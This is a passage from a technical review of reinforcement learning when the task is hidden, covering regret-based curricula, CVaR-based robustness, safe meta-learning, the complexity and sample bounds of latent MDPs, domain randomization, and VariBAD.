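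They prefer regret because an adversary that minimizes return can wall off the goal, so that the agent fails whatever it does and learns nothing. Such a maze has zero regret because the oracle fails too, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by building it.

Because no oracle is available, their method, PAIRED, estimates regret by comparing two agents. It trains three networks: an adversary that builds environments, and a protagonist and an antagonist that act in them. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to raise this estimate, and the protagonist is trained to lower it. If the three reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. Because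 faster solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest mazes that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary did so in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomization did so in none. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%, in the same order. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

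The antagonist is a weak substitute for an oracle in hard environments. If neither agent can solve an environment, its estimated regret is zero even when a solution exists. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes PAIRED's estimate for this kind of failure in problems where the agent must avoid unsafe states, which some settings may make impossible. Training a new policy to near-optimality for each setting would give a better estimate but take much more computation. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes a computationally light alternative that compares the highest return seen so far in an environment with the agent's value estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda et al., 2026) argues that current approximations still miss challenging levels. *Dreaming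 in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably.

### When regret misdirects training

Regret can mislead when the task is hidden, even if it is measured exactly. In the three-lever problem, every policy has a largest regret of at least 4/9, because the agent has to make its first pull without knowing the environment. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that such irreducible regret can stop an agent from learning things it could easily learn.

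One experiment has 64 levers, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the others give −1. In some levels the agent sees which lever is correct. In the rest it doesn't, and all rewards are ten times as large. When the answer is hidden, the agent can do no better than guess at random, which gives a regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, its regret can't exceed 2 even if it always picks a wrong lever. Minimax regret therefore doesn't constrain how the agent plays when it can see the answer. An adversary that maximizes regret almost never shows the agent levels where the answer is visible, and in the experiment the agent stayed close to random on them.

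Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, solves the regret game in stages. After each stage, it removes the levels covered and any others the agent can't tell apart from them, then solves the game for the remaining levels while keeping the earlier behaviour fixed. Their agent always pulled the correct lever when it was visible and did no worse when it was hidden. They built these tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate.

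A regret-based curriculum also changes the prior from which the agent learns. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are rarely icy, where ice is hard to see in advance. Icy roads are difficult, so the curriculum includes many of them, and the car learns to drive slowly even in fine weather. Like other errors in the prior's proportions, this shift does no harm once the agent's observations have revealed the hidden variable.

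The SAMPLR method keeps the difficult levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it draws a hidden state from the posterior implied by the real frequencies and what the agent has seen. It then simulates the agent's action from that state and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state. The car still practices on ice, but learns to choose its speed as if ice were rare. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and the designer must know or estimate how common ice is.

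### Bad tasks and bad luck

CVaR over tasks uses the expected return of each task, so it does not capture randomness within a task, such as the die roll that leaves the maximin mixture with only 0.8 in some episodes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR to the total return of an episode. This covers both epistemic uncertainty, from not knowing the environment, and aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the agent knows it.

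For the three levers with a uniform prior, this version of CVaR favours A-first when $\alpha$ is above 0.75 and S twice when it is below. Randomising between policies never helps, because the CVaR of a mixture can't exceed that of the best policy in it. Whether to count luck depends on the application. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that expected return within each environment makes sense when the agent will act there many times, since good and bad luck then average out. A patient who receives a treatment only once can't rely on this averaging.

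Rigter and colleagues show that the adversary can hurt the agent both by making bad environments more likely and by making bad outcomes more likely within each environment. The product of the factors by which it changes these probabilities cannot exceed $1/\alpha$ along any possible history. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is 5, so an adversary that doubles the probability of a bad environment can make a run of bad luck within it at most 2.5 times as likely.

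They turn this into a game by adding the remaining budget $y$, which starts at $\alpha$, to the visible state and the history:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$ of at most $1/y$, keeping the total probability at 1.
3. The process moves to some $s'$, and the budget becomes $y\,\xi(s')$.

The agent's optimal policy in this game maximizes CVaR in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The game is harder to solve than an ordinary Bayes-adaptive MDP because the adversary has a continuum of choices. The planner RA-BAMCP searches a tree of possible futures by simulation and uses a statistical model of the results so far to suggest which of the adversary's choices to try next.

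Rigter and colleagues tested RA-BAMCP on a betting game and a driving problem. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to six times with an unknown chance of winning. In the driving problem, it has to learn how fast traffic moves on four types of road. The table compares RA-BAMCP over 2,000 episodes with a similar planner that maximizes average return.

| Planner | Betting: average | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: average | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: worst 3% |
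|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0 | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| RA-BAMCP, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| RA-BAMCP, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

At $\alpha = 0.03$, the betting agent hardly bets and keeps its 10 units. In the driving problem, acting cautiously lowers the average return considerably but raises the return in the worst 3% of cases from 5.56 to 23.51. A policy-gradient method does slightly better in the worst 3%, with 23.92, but worse in the worst 20%, with 24.70.

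The betting game also shows why a cautious planner needs the whole prior. The average chance of winning is 10/11. A planner that treats this average as the true chance puts the probability of six straight losses below one in a million. Under the actual prior, that probability is about 1.9%, because each loss makes it more likely that the game is a bad one. When Rigter and colleagues ran a CVaR planner on the averaged model with $\alpha = 0.03$, it lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes. RA-BAMCP avoids this by computing the posterior at every point in its search, which restricts it to simple priors and fairly small problems.

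### Training on the hard tasks

For larger problems, the designer has to build CVaR into meta-training. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) returns to CVaR over tasks, which suits gradient methods because the policy affects how well the agent does in each task but not how often each task comes up. The gradient of CVaR is therefore the average policy gradient over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. With CVaR of the total return in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy also changes how likely the bad outcomes are, and common ways of reducing noise in the gradient bias it.

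Their simplest method, CVaR-ML, plays a batch of tasks and trains only on the worst ones. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it throws away 95% of the data. Their main method, RoML, tries to draw the hard tasks in the first place:

1. Play a batch of tasks and train on all of them with an existing meta-learning algorithm.
2. Find the tasks with the lowest returns, correcting for how much the sampler already favours them.
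3. Adjust the sampler's parameters to make such tasks more likely in the next batch.

If the sampler drew exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, ordinary training on them would follow the gradient of CVaR without wasting data. The agent would also learn to expect hard tasks more often than they occur. This is appropriate for CVaR, because the CVaR-optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for the adversary's reweighted prior, but it was a flaw in the icy-road example, where the designer wanted the best average.

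In one test, the agent can cross a bridge or take a longer, safe route. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the amount of rain is the hidden task variable. An agent trained with the meta-learning algorithm VariBAD crossed the bridge and occasionally fell. An agent trained with RoML on top of VariBAD, with $\alpha = 0.01$, learned to take the long route, and its average return remained competitive.

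Greenberg and colleagues also ran 18 experiments with simulated robots, using VariBAD or another meta-learning algorithm, PEARL, with $\alpha = 0.05$. RoML improved the CVaR in all 18 and the average return in 5. With VariBAD, the CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259 for a running robot of varying mass, but only from 1,365 to 1,368 for a four-legged robot with a varying body. With PEARL, one gain was a single point, from 1,140 to 1,141. CVaR-ML failed to learn in any of the running-robot environments. When the running robot's mass varied, CVaR-ML scored 38 and PAIRED scored 438, though PAIRED was designed to reduce regret rather than raise CVaR.

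RoML requires a known task distribution and some control over which tasks appear in training. The designer must also choose a family of distributions for the sampler. If the distributions in that family each have a single peak, RoML can't concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks at once.

### Staying safe before the task is known

A low return in one task can be worth accepting, but some failures are not. Suppose lever A breaks the machine in environment 2 and lever B breaks it in environment 1. An agent with a uniform prior then has a 1/2 probability of breaking the machine if it first pulls A or B. Pulling S is safe but gives no information about the environment, so the agent's belief never changes. If it must avoid a breakdown with a probability of at least 95%, it therefore has to keep pulling S.

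If we add a fourth lever that gives no reward but safely reveals the environment, the agent can pull it once and then choose the right lever for the remaining nine pulls. This raises its average return over ten pulls from 6 to 8.1.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define safety over the visible state $x$ and the belief $b$ together. Their safety value $Q(x,b,a)$ is the highest achievable probability that the agent never becomes unsafe after taking action $a$. It satisfies

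$$Q(x,b,a) = g(x) \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid x,b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(x',b',a'),$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the agent is currently safe and 0 if not, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the state and belief after observation $o$. The same state can be safe under one belief and dangerous under another. In the example above, A has a safety value of 1/2 before the agent uses the fourth lever and 1 after that lever has revealed environment 1.

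$Q = 0$ everywhere also satisfies the equation, so an algorithm that looks for any solution may find the wrong one. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, in which the episode ends after each step with a small fixed probability. This version has only one solution, the highest probability of staying safe until the episode ends. For any fixed policy, the probability of staying safe until the episode ends approaches the probability of staying safe forever as the chance of ending at each step goes to 0.

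The algorithm replaces the exact belief with a neural network's summary of the agent's experience. One policy proposes actions that earn reward, and another looks for the safest action. If the estimated safety value of the first policy's action is too low, the agent takes the second policy's action instead.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one set of tasks, the robot had to run forwards or backwards, with a limit of 6. In the other, it had to match a hidden target speed between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5, so about half the targets exceeded the limit. PEARL earned high returns but often broke the limit. Adding a penalty for expected violations to PEARL reduced violations, but not to near zero. The new method had almost no violations and competitive returns, in three training runs per setting.

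These tests leave out the hardest part of the problem because the speed limit is the same in every task and only the rewards differ. The robot can therefore tell whether it is running too fast without knowing its task. In a harder test, the limit would depend on the hidden task, or the robot would have to risk breaking the limit to identify the task.

### When the prior is wrong

Li and colleagues' safety value is a probability under the agent's belief, so a wrong prior can make a dangerous action look safe. If pulling A breaks the machine only in environment 2, and the agent's prior gives environment 1 a probability of 98%, pulling A meets the 95% requirement. If the two environments are equally common, pulling A breaks the machine half the time.

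CVaR over tasks protects against errors of this kind up to a known size. As long as no task is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as the prior assumes, the agent's true average return is at least its CVaR. Sharma and colleagues tested this in a simulated treatment problem with 15 types of patient, each responding differently to three treatments. Their prior gave one type a probability of 25% and each of the others about 5%. They then shifted the true frequencies adversarially away from the prior. The policy that maximized average return did best when the prior was right, but its performance fell quickly as the prior became less accurate. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the policy was much less sensitive to the error but earned less under the original prior. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the policy was still more robust than the average-maximizing one and lost only a little return under the original prior.

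None of this protects against a task that the prior leaves out, because that task's probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Planning for the worst training task has the same limit. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) modifies MAML to minimize its largest loss over the training tasks, which is equivalent to preparing for every reweighting of them. Its guarantee for new tasks covers only mixtures of the training tasks. For example, the maximin mixture for the three levers earns 4/3 on average whatever the frequencies of environments 1 and 2, but 0 in the third environment.

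To protect against the third environment, the designer has to include it in training. With exact Bayesian updating and enough pulls, even a probability of one in a million would be enough, because once A and B have both given no reward, only the third environment remains possible and the agent switches to S. A trained network would encounter that case too rarely to learn to switch. Oversampling hard tasks, as RoML does, can provide enough examples, but only of environments that the designer's simulator can produce.

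## What can be guaranteed and what it costs

A designer who wants the best policy for a hidden environment has to plan over beliefs, and may first have to learn what the possible environments are. Both tasks are hard for general POMDPs. Latent MDPs have more structure, because the hidden variable never changes and the agent sees the rest of the state. This structure helps a lot with learning but less with planning.

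### Planning with known environments

Complexity theory groups problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore lead to fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

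Planning over a finite horizon is in P for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. POMDPs are harder partly because the number of possible policies grows quickly with the horizon. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are 27 deterministic policies for two steps and about 618 trillion for five. For POMDPs with an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given return.

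Exact planning for a latent MDP is still PSPACE-hard, although the hidden variable is fixed. Kwon and colleagues (2021) note that even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that worst-case planning for a list of POMDPs is also PSPACE-complete, so an adversary doesn't make the problem harder either. The agent needs to mix at most as many deterministic policies as there are environments. Each policy may be exponentially large, but the algorithm doesn't have to store it. It works through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, records each branch's reward in each environment, and then erases the branch.

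Brice and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that uses more memory. It works backwards from the last step and discards any policy that another policy matches or beats in every environment. On a 4×4 RockSample grid with two rocks and seven steps, the new algorithm took 154 seconds, while AB-HSVI, set to allow no error, didn't finish within an hour. Seven steps was the longest horizon the new algorithm could solve.

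A fixed hidden variable helps when there are few environments. The belief then consists of a few numbers, so a planner can approximate the optimal policy by considering only a grid of beliefs. For a given grid spacing, planning time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and time steps but exponential in the number of environments. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 beliefs for two environments, 4.6 million for five and 4.3 trillion for ten.

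Restricting the problem to a list of MDPs also helps when the agent must reach a target with probability 1 in every environment. For general POMDPs this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) shows that it is PSPACE-complete for a list of MDPs. Once the agent has ruled out an environment, it never has to consider it again. With ten environments, the set of candidates can shrink at most nine times, and the algorithm can treat the stretches between these changes separately. In a general POMDP, a state that the agent has ruled out may become possible again after the next move. Even for a list of MDPs, however, the policy may need memory exponential in the number of environments.

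### Which kinds of uncertainty make planning hard

Bovy and colleagues (2026) analyze how the difficulty of finite-horizon planning changes when the agent wants the best worst-case return over a list of environments instead of the best return in a single one.

| What the agent observes | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | In P | PSPACE-complete, even if only the state labels differ |
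| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with no randomness in transitions or observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The full state or nothing, with a chance that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The full state or nothing, with the same chance everywhere | NP-complete | NP-complete if only this chance differs |
| Part of the state, in general | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

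In a blind problem, where the agent observes nothing, a deterministic policy is a list of actions, which is easy to check. Adding environments doesn't change this, because a random choice among blind problems is also a blind problem.

Uncertainty about labels can make a decision problem harder. In the two-room example, suppose each room has a number on its wall, and the two environments number the rooms differently. An agent that knows its environment can tell from the number which room it is in, but an agent that doesn't know its environment can't. The hardness proof uses the same idea in a problem with many similar branches. Their labels rotate from one environment to the next, so any label could belong to any branch.

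If the environments differ only in the probability that a sensor reveals the state, and this probability is the same in every state, the planner can solve the problem for the least reliable sensor. A policy optimal for that sensor does at least as well with a more reliable one.

Designers often limit an agent's memory to simplify planning, but with several environments this can make planning harder. The lock from the section on worst-case robustness opens only if the agent presses A twice in environment 1 or B twice in environment 2. If a memoryless agent presses A with probability $p$ on the first step and $q$ on the second, the lock opens with probability $pq$ in environment 1 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ in environment 2, so the planner has to solve for products of unknowns. An agent with memory can instead draw a whole sequence of presses at random, which makes both chances linear in the probabilities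 of the sequences.

Bovy and colleagues show that finding the best memoryless policy for several environments is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE. For an agent that observes nothing, planning is NP-complete if the agent has at least as many memory states as there are environments, because it can then remember which action sequence it drew. If the memory limit may be as low as 90% of the number of environments, planning is ∃ℝ-complete. For general POMDPs, planning is ∃ℝ-complete even with one memory state per environment, since the agent may need its memory for what it observes.

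### Learning the environments from experience

A planner knows the list of environments, but a learner may have to discover it from many episodes, without ever finding out which environment each one was in. Kwon and colleagues (2021) prove that there are latent MDPs with $M$ environments, $S$ states and $A$ actions in which finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average return takes at least on the order of

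$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}$$

episodes. Their proof uses a combination lock with decoys. Take three equally likely environments, ten buttons and a secret code of three digits. At each step the agent presses one button and either goes on to the next step or is stuck until the episode ends.

| Step | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the correct button goes on | Every button goes on | Every button except the correct one goes on |
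| 2 | Only the correct button goes on | Every button except the correct one goes on | Only the correct button goes on |
| 3 | The correct button gives a reward of 1 | No reward | No reward |

Whatever the agent presses first, the episode continues in environment 2 and in exactly one of the other two environments. Whatever it presses next, the episode continues in exactly one of the remaining two. The agent therefore reaches the third step in a third of episodes, however good its first two presses were, and gets no feedback on individual digits. It has to search among all 1,000 codes and can rule one out only when it reaches the third step without getting a reward. The search takes about 1,500 episodes on average.

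If someone revealed the environment after each episode, the agent could find the code one digit at a time. It would make at most 27 wrong guesses in environment 1, which comes up in a third of episodes, so about 80 episodes would be enough. An agent that already knew the code would just enter it, so planning is trivial and all the difficulty in this problem comes from learning.

To get the general bound, Kwon and colleagues replace each step of the lock with a tree of states, which raises the number of choices per step from $A$ to about $SA/M$. They also make the final reward a coin toss that the correct code biases by only $\epsilon$. With 30 states, 10 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 2.25 million episodes for two environments, 100 million for three and 78 billion for five, up to a constant factor.

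For general POMDPs, the corresponding bound grows like $A^H$, where $H$ is the horizon. Having $M$ in the exponent instead of $H$ greatly improves the bound when episodes are long and environments are few. The reason is easiest to see when the environments are deterministic. If the same action in the same situation leads to different results in different episodes, each result rules out at least one environment. This can happen at most $M-1$ times in an episode, so most of the history contains no information about which environment the agent is in.

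Kwon and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into an algorithm for deterministic environments and left the general case open. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) settled it for a constant number of environments. Its algorithm needs a number of episodes that is a polynomial in $S$ and $A$, all raised to the power $M$, which matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data so far, looks for a policy for which these models predict different results, and tries out variations of that policy. The analysis only has to consider what happens at up to $2M-1$ of an episode's $H$ steps.

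With information about the environment, a learner can avoid needing exponentially many episodes. If it finds out the environment after each episode, its total shortfall over $K$ episodes, compared with always playing the best policy, grows like $\sqrt{K}$. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a weak hint before the episode also helps, but the shortfall then grows like $K^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate without needing exponentially many episodes. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000 and $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The shortfall is larger with the hint because the algorithm first explores with policies that ignore it, while the best policy uses it.

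### What separation buys

The decoys in the lock work because the environments often behave identically. A common way to exclude such cases is to assume strong separation, which requires that, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two environments differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation. This means that the two environments assign some set of next states probabilities that differ by at least $\delta$.

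Under this assumption, every step provides evidence about the environment, whatever the agent does. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions over histories of $h$ states in two environments that start in the same state. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, show that their overlap satisfies

$$\sum_{x} \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)} \;\le\; e^{-\delta^2 (h-1)/2}.$$

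With $M$ equally likely environments, an agent that picks the most probable one is wrong with probability at most $(M-1)/2$ times this bound. For ten environments and $\delta = 0.2$, about 300 steps are enough for the agent to be right 99% of the time. Halving $\delta$ to 0.1 raises this to about 1,200 steps, but increasing the number of environments to 100 while keeping $\delta = 0.2$ raises it only to about 425.

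Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that learning with a polynomial number of episodes requires a horizon of at least order $\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$. A horizon of order $\log(MS/\epsilon\delta)/\delta^2$ is enough, so the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. Earlier guarantees needed a horizon much longer than the number of state-action pairs or, in Kwon and colleagues (2021), a horizon proportional to $1/\delta^4$ and other assumptions.

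Separation also speeds up planning. The planner only has to consider histories up to the point where the agent can identify the environment. After that, it can treat the environment as known. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows like $n^{\log n}$ instead of $2^n$. Under a standard conjecture about the hardness of NP-complete problems, no algorithm can do much better.

Strong separation is demanding. The three-lever problem doesn't meet it, even with the last reward counted as part of the state, because S gives the same reward in both environments. Chen and colleagues therefore extend their learning result to problems in which evidence about which environment the agent is in accumulates over a history under every policy, even if some steps provide none. This still excludes the three-lever problem, since an agent that pulls S every time gets no such evidence.

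### From the simulator to the real world

In robotics, the designer usually has a simulator and doesn't need to discover the environments. With domain randomization, the agent trains in a simulator whose parameters are redrawn every episode, then acts in the real world without further training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, model this as a latent MDP with a uniform prior over the simulator's settings. They assume that one setting matches the real world and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return.

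They then bound this policy's regret in the real world, which they call the sim-to-real gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $H$. The table shows how the bound grows with the horizon, leaving out logarithmic factors in the rows with $\sqrt{H}$.

| Simulator settings | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, any two of which differ clearly for at least one state and action | $\log^3 H$ |
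| Finitely many, with no such condition | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Infinitely many, including enough that resemble the real world | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Infinitely many, too few of which resemble the real world | Up to $H$ |
| Any, if the agent may be unable to undo a mistake | Up to $H$ |

The first three rows assume that in every environment the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. This lets the agent travel to a place where the environments differ, and recover afterwards. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, as it does in the earlier variant where a wrong lever breaks the machine. If the agent pulls A and breaks the machine, it loses 0.8 on every later pull in environment 2. If it plays safe with S, it loses 0.4 on every pull in environment 1.

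The proof doesn't need to know how the trained policy behaves. Suppose some other policy, the base policy, has a gap of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments. Its average gap is then at most $C$. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$. Since no gap is negative, even the largest of the $M$ gaps can't exceed their sum:

$$\text{gap in the real world} \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{gap}_m \;\le\; MC .$$

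In the three-lever problem with two pulls, the minimax regret policy can serve as the base policy, with a gap of 4/9 in each environment. A-first therefore has a bound of 8/9, and its actual gaps are 0 and 0.8.

The remaining step is to find a good base policy. If the environments are separated, the base policy goes to the informative states, collects samples until only one environment is plausible, and then follows the optimal policy for that environment. If they aren't, two environments may be too similar to tell apart, and Chen and colleagues (2021) use a learning algorithm for infinite-horizon MDPs as the base policy.

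A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt{H}$ comes from. If two environments differ by $\delta$, telling them apart takes about $1/\delta^2$ steps, and acting on the wrong one loses about $\delta$ per step. The total loss is about $1/\delta$ if the episode is long enough to tell them apart and $\delta H$ otherwise. The worst case is $\delta = 1/\sqrt{H}$, where both expressions equal $\sqrt{H}$. With 10,000 steps, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the loss is about 100. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ in the worst case.

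These upper bounds hold only if the agent has memory. In the three-lever problem, A-first has a gap of at most 0.8 for any number of pulls, whereas the best memoryless policy, which always pulls S, has a gap of 0.4 per pull in environment 1. Randomizing the simulator without giving the agent memory can therefore leave a gap that grows in proportion to $H$.

For infinitely many environments, the bound replaces the factor $M$ with one over the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, so wide randomization makes the bound much looser. For example, if "close" means that each of five independent parameters falls in a window a tenth as wide as its range, the probability is 1 in 100,000, and the bound multiplies the base policy's gap by 100,000.

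### Fitting the simulator to recorded data

Recorded data from the real system can narrow the distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that chooses the distribution over simulator parameters that makes the recorded transitions most likely, then trains the agent on simulators drawn from it. They prove that the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the simulator can match the real world, that its predictions vary continuously with the parameters, and that the data are informative enough to identify the parameters. Under a stronger smoothness condition, the fitted distribution converges with probability 1. Without that condition, they prove only that the probability that it is close to the true parameters approaches 1.

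By the base-policy argument, if the fitted distribution gives the real environment a probability of at least $\alpha$, the gap is at most $C/\alpha$ instead of $MC$. With $M = 100$ environments and $\alpha = 1/2$, the factor multiplying $C$ falls from 100 to 2. Fickinger and colleagues also tighten the bound for separated environments under uniform randomization, so that it grows like $\log H$ instead of $\log^3 H$.

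If the data don't distinguish some parameters, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but not necessarily the true parameters. In the three-lever problem, recordings of S alone fit either environment perfectly, so the method might put all the weight on environment 1. An agent trained on that distribution has no reason to switch after a zero, so it could keep pulling A in environment 2 and earn nothing. A uniform prior would have been safer. The convergence results also don't specify how much data is enough, so a designer can't use them to decide when to stop randomizing widely.

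### How far worst-case theorems predict practice

A hardness theorem shows that no algorithm can be fast on every problem, including locks designed to be hard. Typical problems may be much easier. Kwon and colleagues (2021) tested their learning algorithm on randomly generated latent MDPs with seven environments, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps. The algorithm converged to the optimal policy when they revealed the environment after each episode. When it had to infer the environment, it still converged to the optimal policy from a good initial model, even if the environments were poorly separated, but it got stuck with a worse policy from a random one. In these experiments, the initial model mattered more than the separation that the learning guarantee requires.

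The planner was Q-MDP, a fast heuristic that assumes the agent will learn the hidden state right after its next action, whichever action it takes. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information. It worked well on the random problems, where ordinary actions probably reveal a lot about the hidden state. In the three-lever problem, it would pull S twice, like the 1965 heuristic described earlier.

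The positive theorems are also loose at realistic sizes. For ten environments, a $D$ of 10 steps and an episode of 10,000 steps, the bound of Chen and colleagues (2021) for environments without separation is about 107,000 if the unknown constant is 1, which is ten times the largest possible loss. The bound becomes informative only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, so it can't explain why domain randomization works on real robots, whose episodes are far shorter. The way the bound grows is more useful than its size, since it predicts that memory helps most when episodes are long and the agent can recover from its mistakes.

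The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return across the simulated environments. If the trained policy's average return is $\eta$ below the highest, the bound on the gap rises from $MC$ to $M(C+\eta)$, so a small shortfall in simulation can accompany a large one in the real world. For example, with 100 simulated environments, a policy that fails completely in one of them loses only about 1% of its average return, but that environment may be the one that matches the real world.

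## Building adaptive agents: general memory or explicit task inference

An agent that doesn't know its task has to act on its history or on a belief computed from that history. A designer can build such an agent in two ways. One is to train a single network with a general-purpose memory on reward alone, as in RL², so that it has to learn that the task stays fixed and can be inferred. The other is to build this structure into the agent by training one part to infer the task and another to act on the result.

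General memory suits any POMDP, including those where the hidden state keeps changing, but the network has to learn what to remember from a noisy reward signal. Explicit task inference provides a clearer training signal, and it can ignore the order of observations, which doesn't matter when the task is fixed. But it can go wrong when its assumptions don't hold.

### VariBAD: acting on a learned belief

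VariBAD is the best-known method that infers the task explicitly. It needs no list of tasks and no labels. It describes each task by a short vector $z$, whose meaning emerges during training, and uses three networks:

1. A recurrent encoder reads each new state, action and reward and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over $z$. This distribution, $q(z \mid h_t)$, is the agent's approximate belief after the history $h_t$.
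2. The policy receives the visible state together with this mean and variance, and chooses an action.
3. During training, a decoder takes a sample of $z$ and predicts every next state and reward in the trial from the state and action before it.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximizing

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(z \mid h_{t-1})\big) \Big),$$

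where $\tau$ stands for all the states and rewards of the trial, given the actions. The first term is high when $z$ helps the decoder predict them. The second discourages the belief from changing more than the new evidence requires. The policy learns from reward with PPO, and its gradients normally don't reach the encoder. At test time the agent doesn't use the decoder, all weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only by updating its belief.

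At each step the encoder's input covers only the past, but the decoder must also predict the future. Suppose an agent in the three-lever problem has pulled A and received no reward. To reconstruct that pull, $z$ doesn't need to contain any information about B. If the agent then pulls B, the decoder has to predict a reward of 0.8 from the same $z$, so $z$ must contain what the pull of A implied about B.

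*VariBAD* tests this on the small grid with a hidden goal. When the decoder predicted only the past, the belief assigned almost no probability to reward in any unvisited cell, although one of them contained the goal. When it predicted only the future, the belief sometimes assigned probability to reward in cells the agent had already ruled out. Predicting both produced a sensible belief.

On this grid, VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal policy in 4 of 20 training runs and RL² in none, but both came close in the other runs. The agents had trained on trials of four episodes. When trials ran longer, RL²'s return fell, while VariBAD's belief stayed stable. On simulated robots that had to discover a direction, speed or goal, VariBAD and RL² were the only methods that adapted within the first episode. VariBAD achieved a higher return than RL² on all but one of these problems.

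The largest differences came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. In its ML1 tests, the arm practises one skill with varying hidden goals. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Test episode | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

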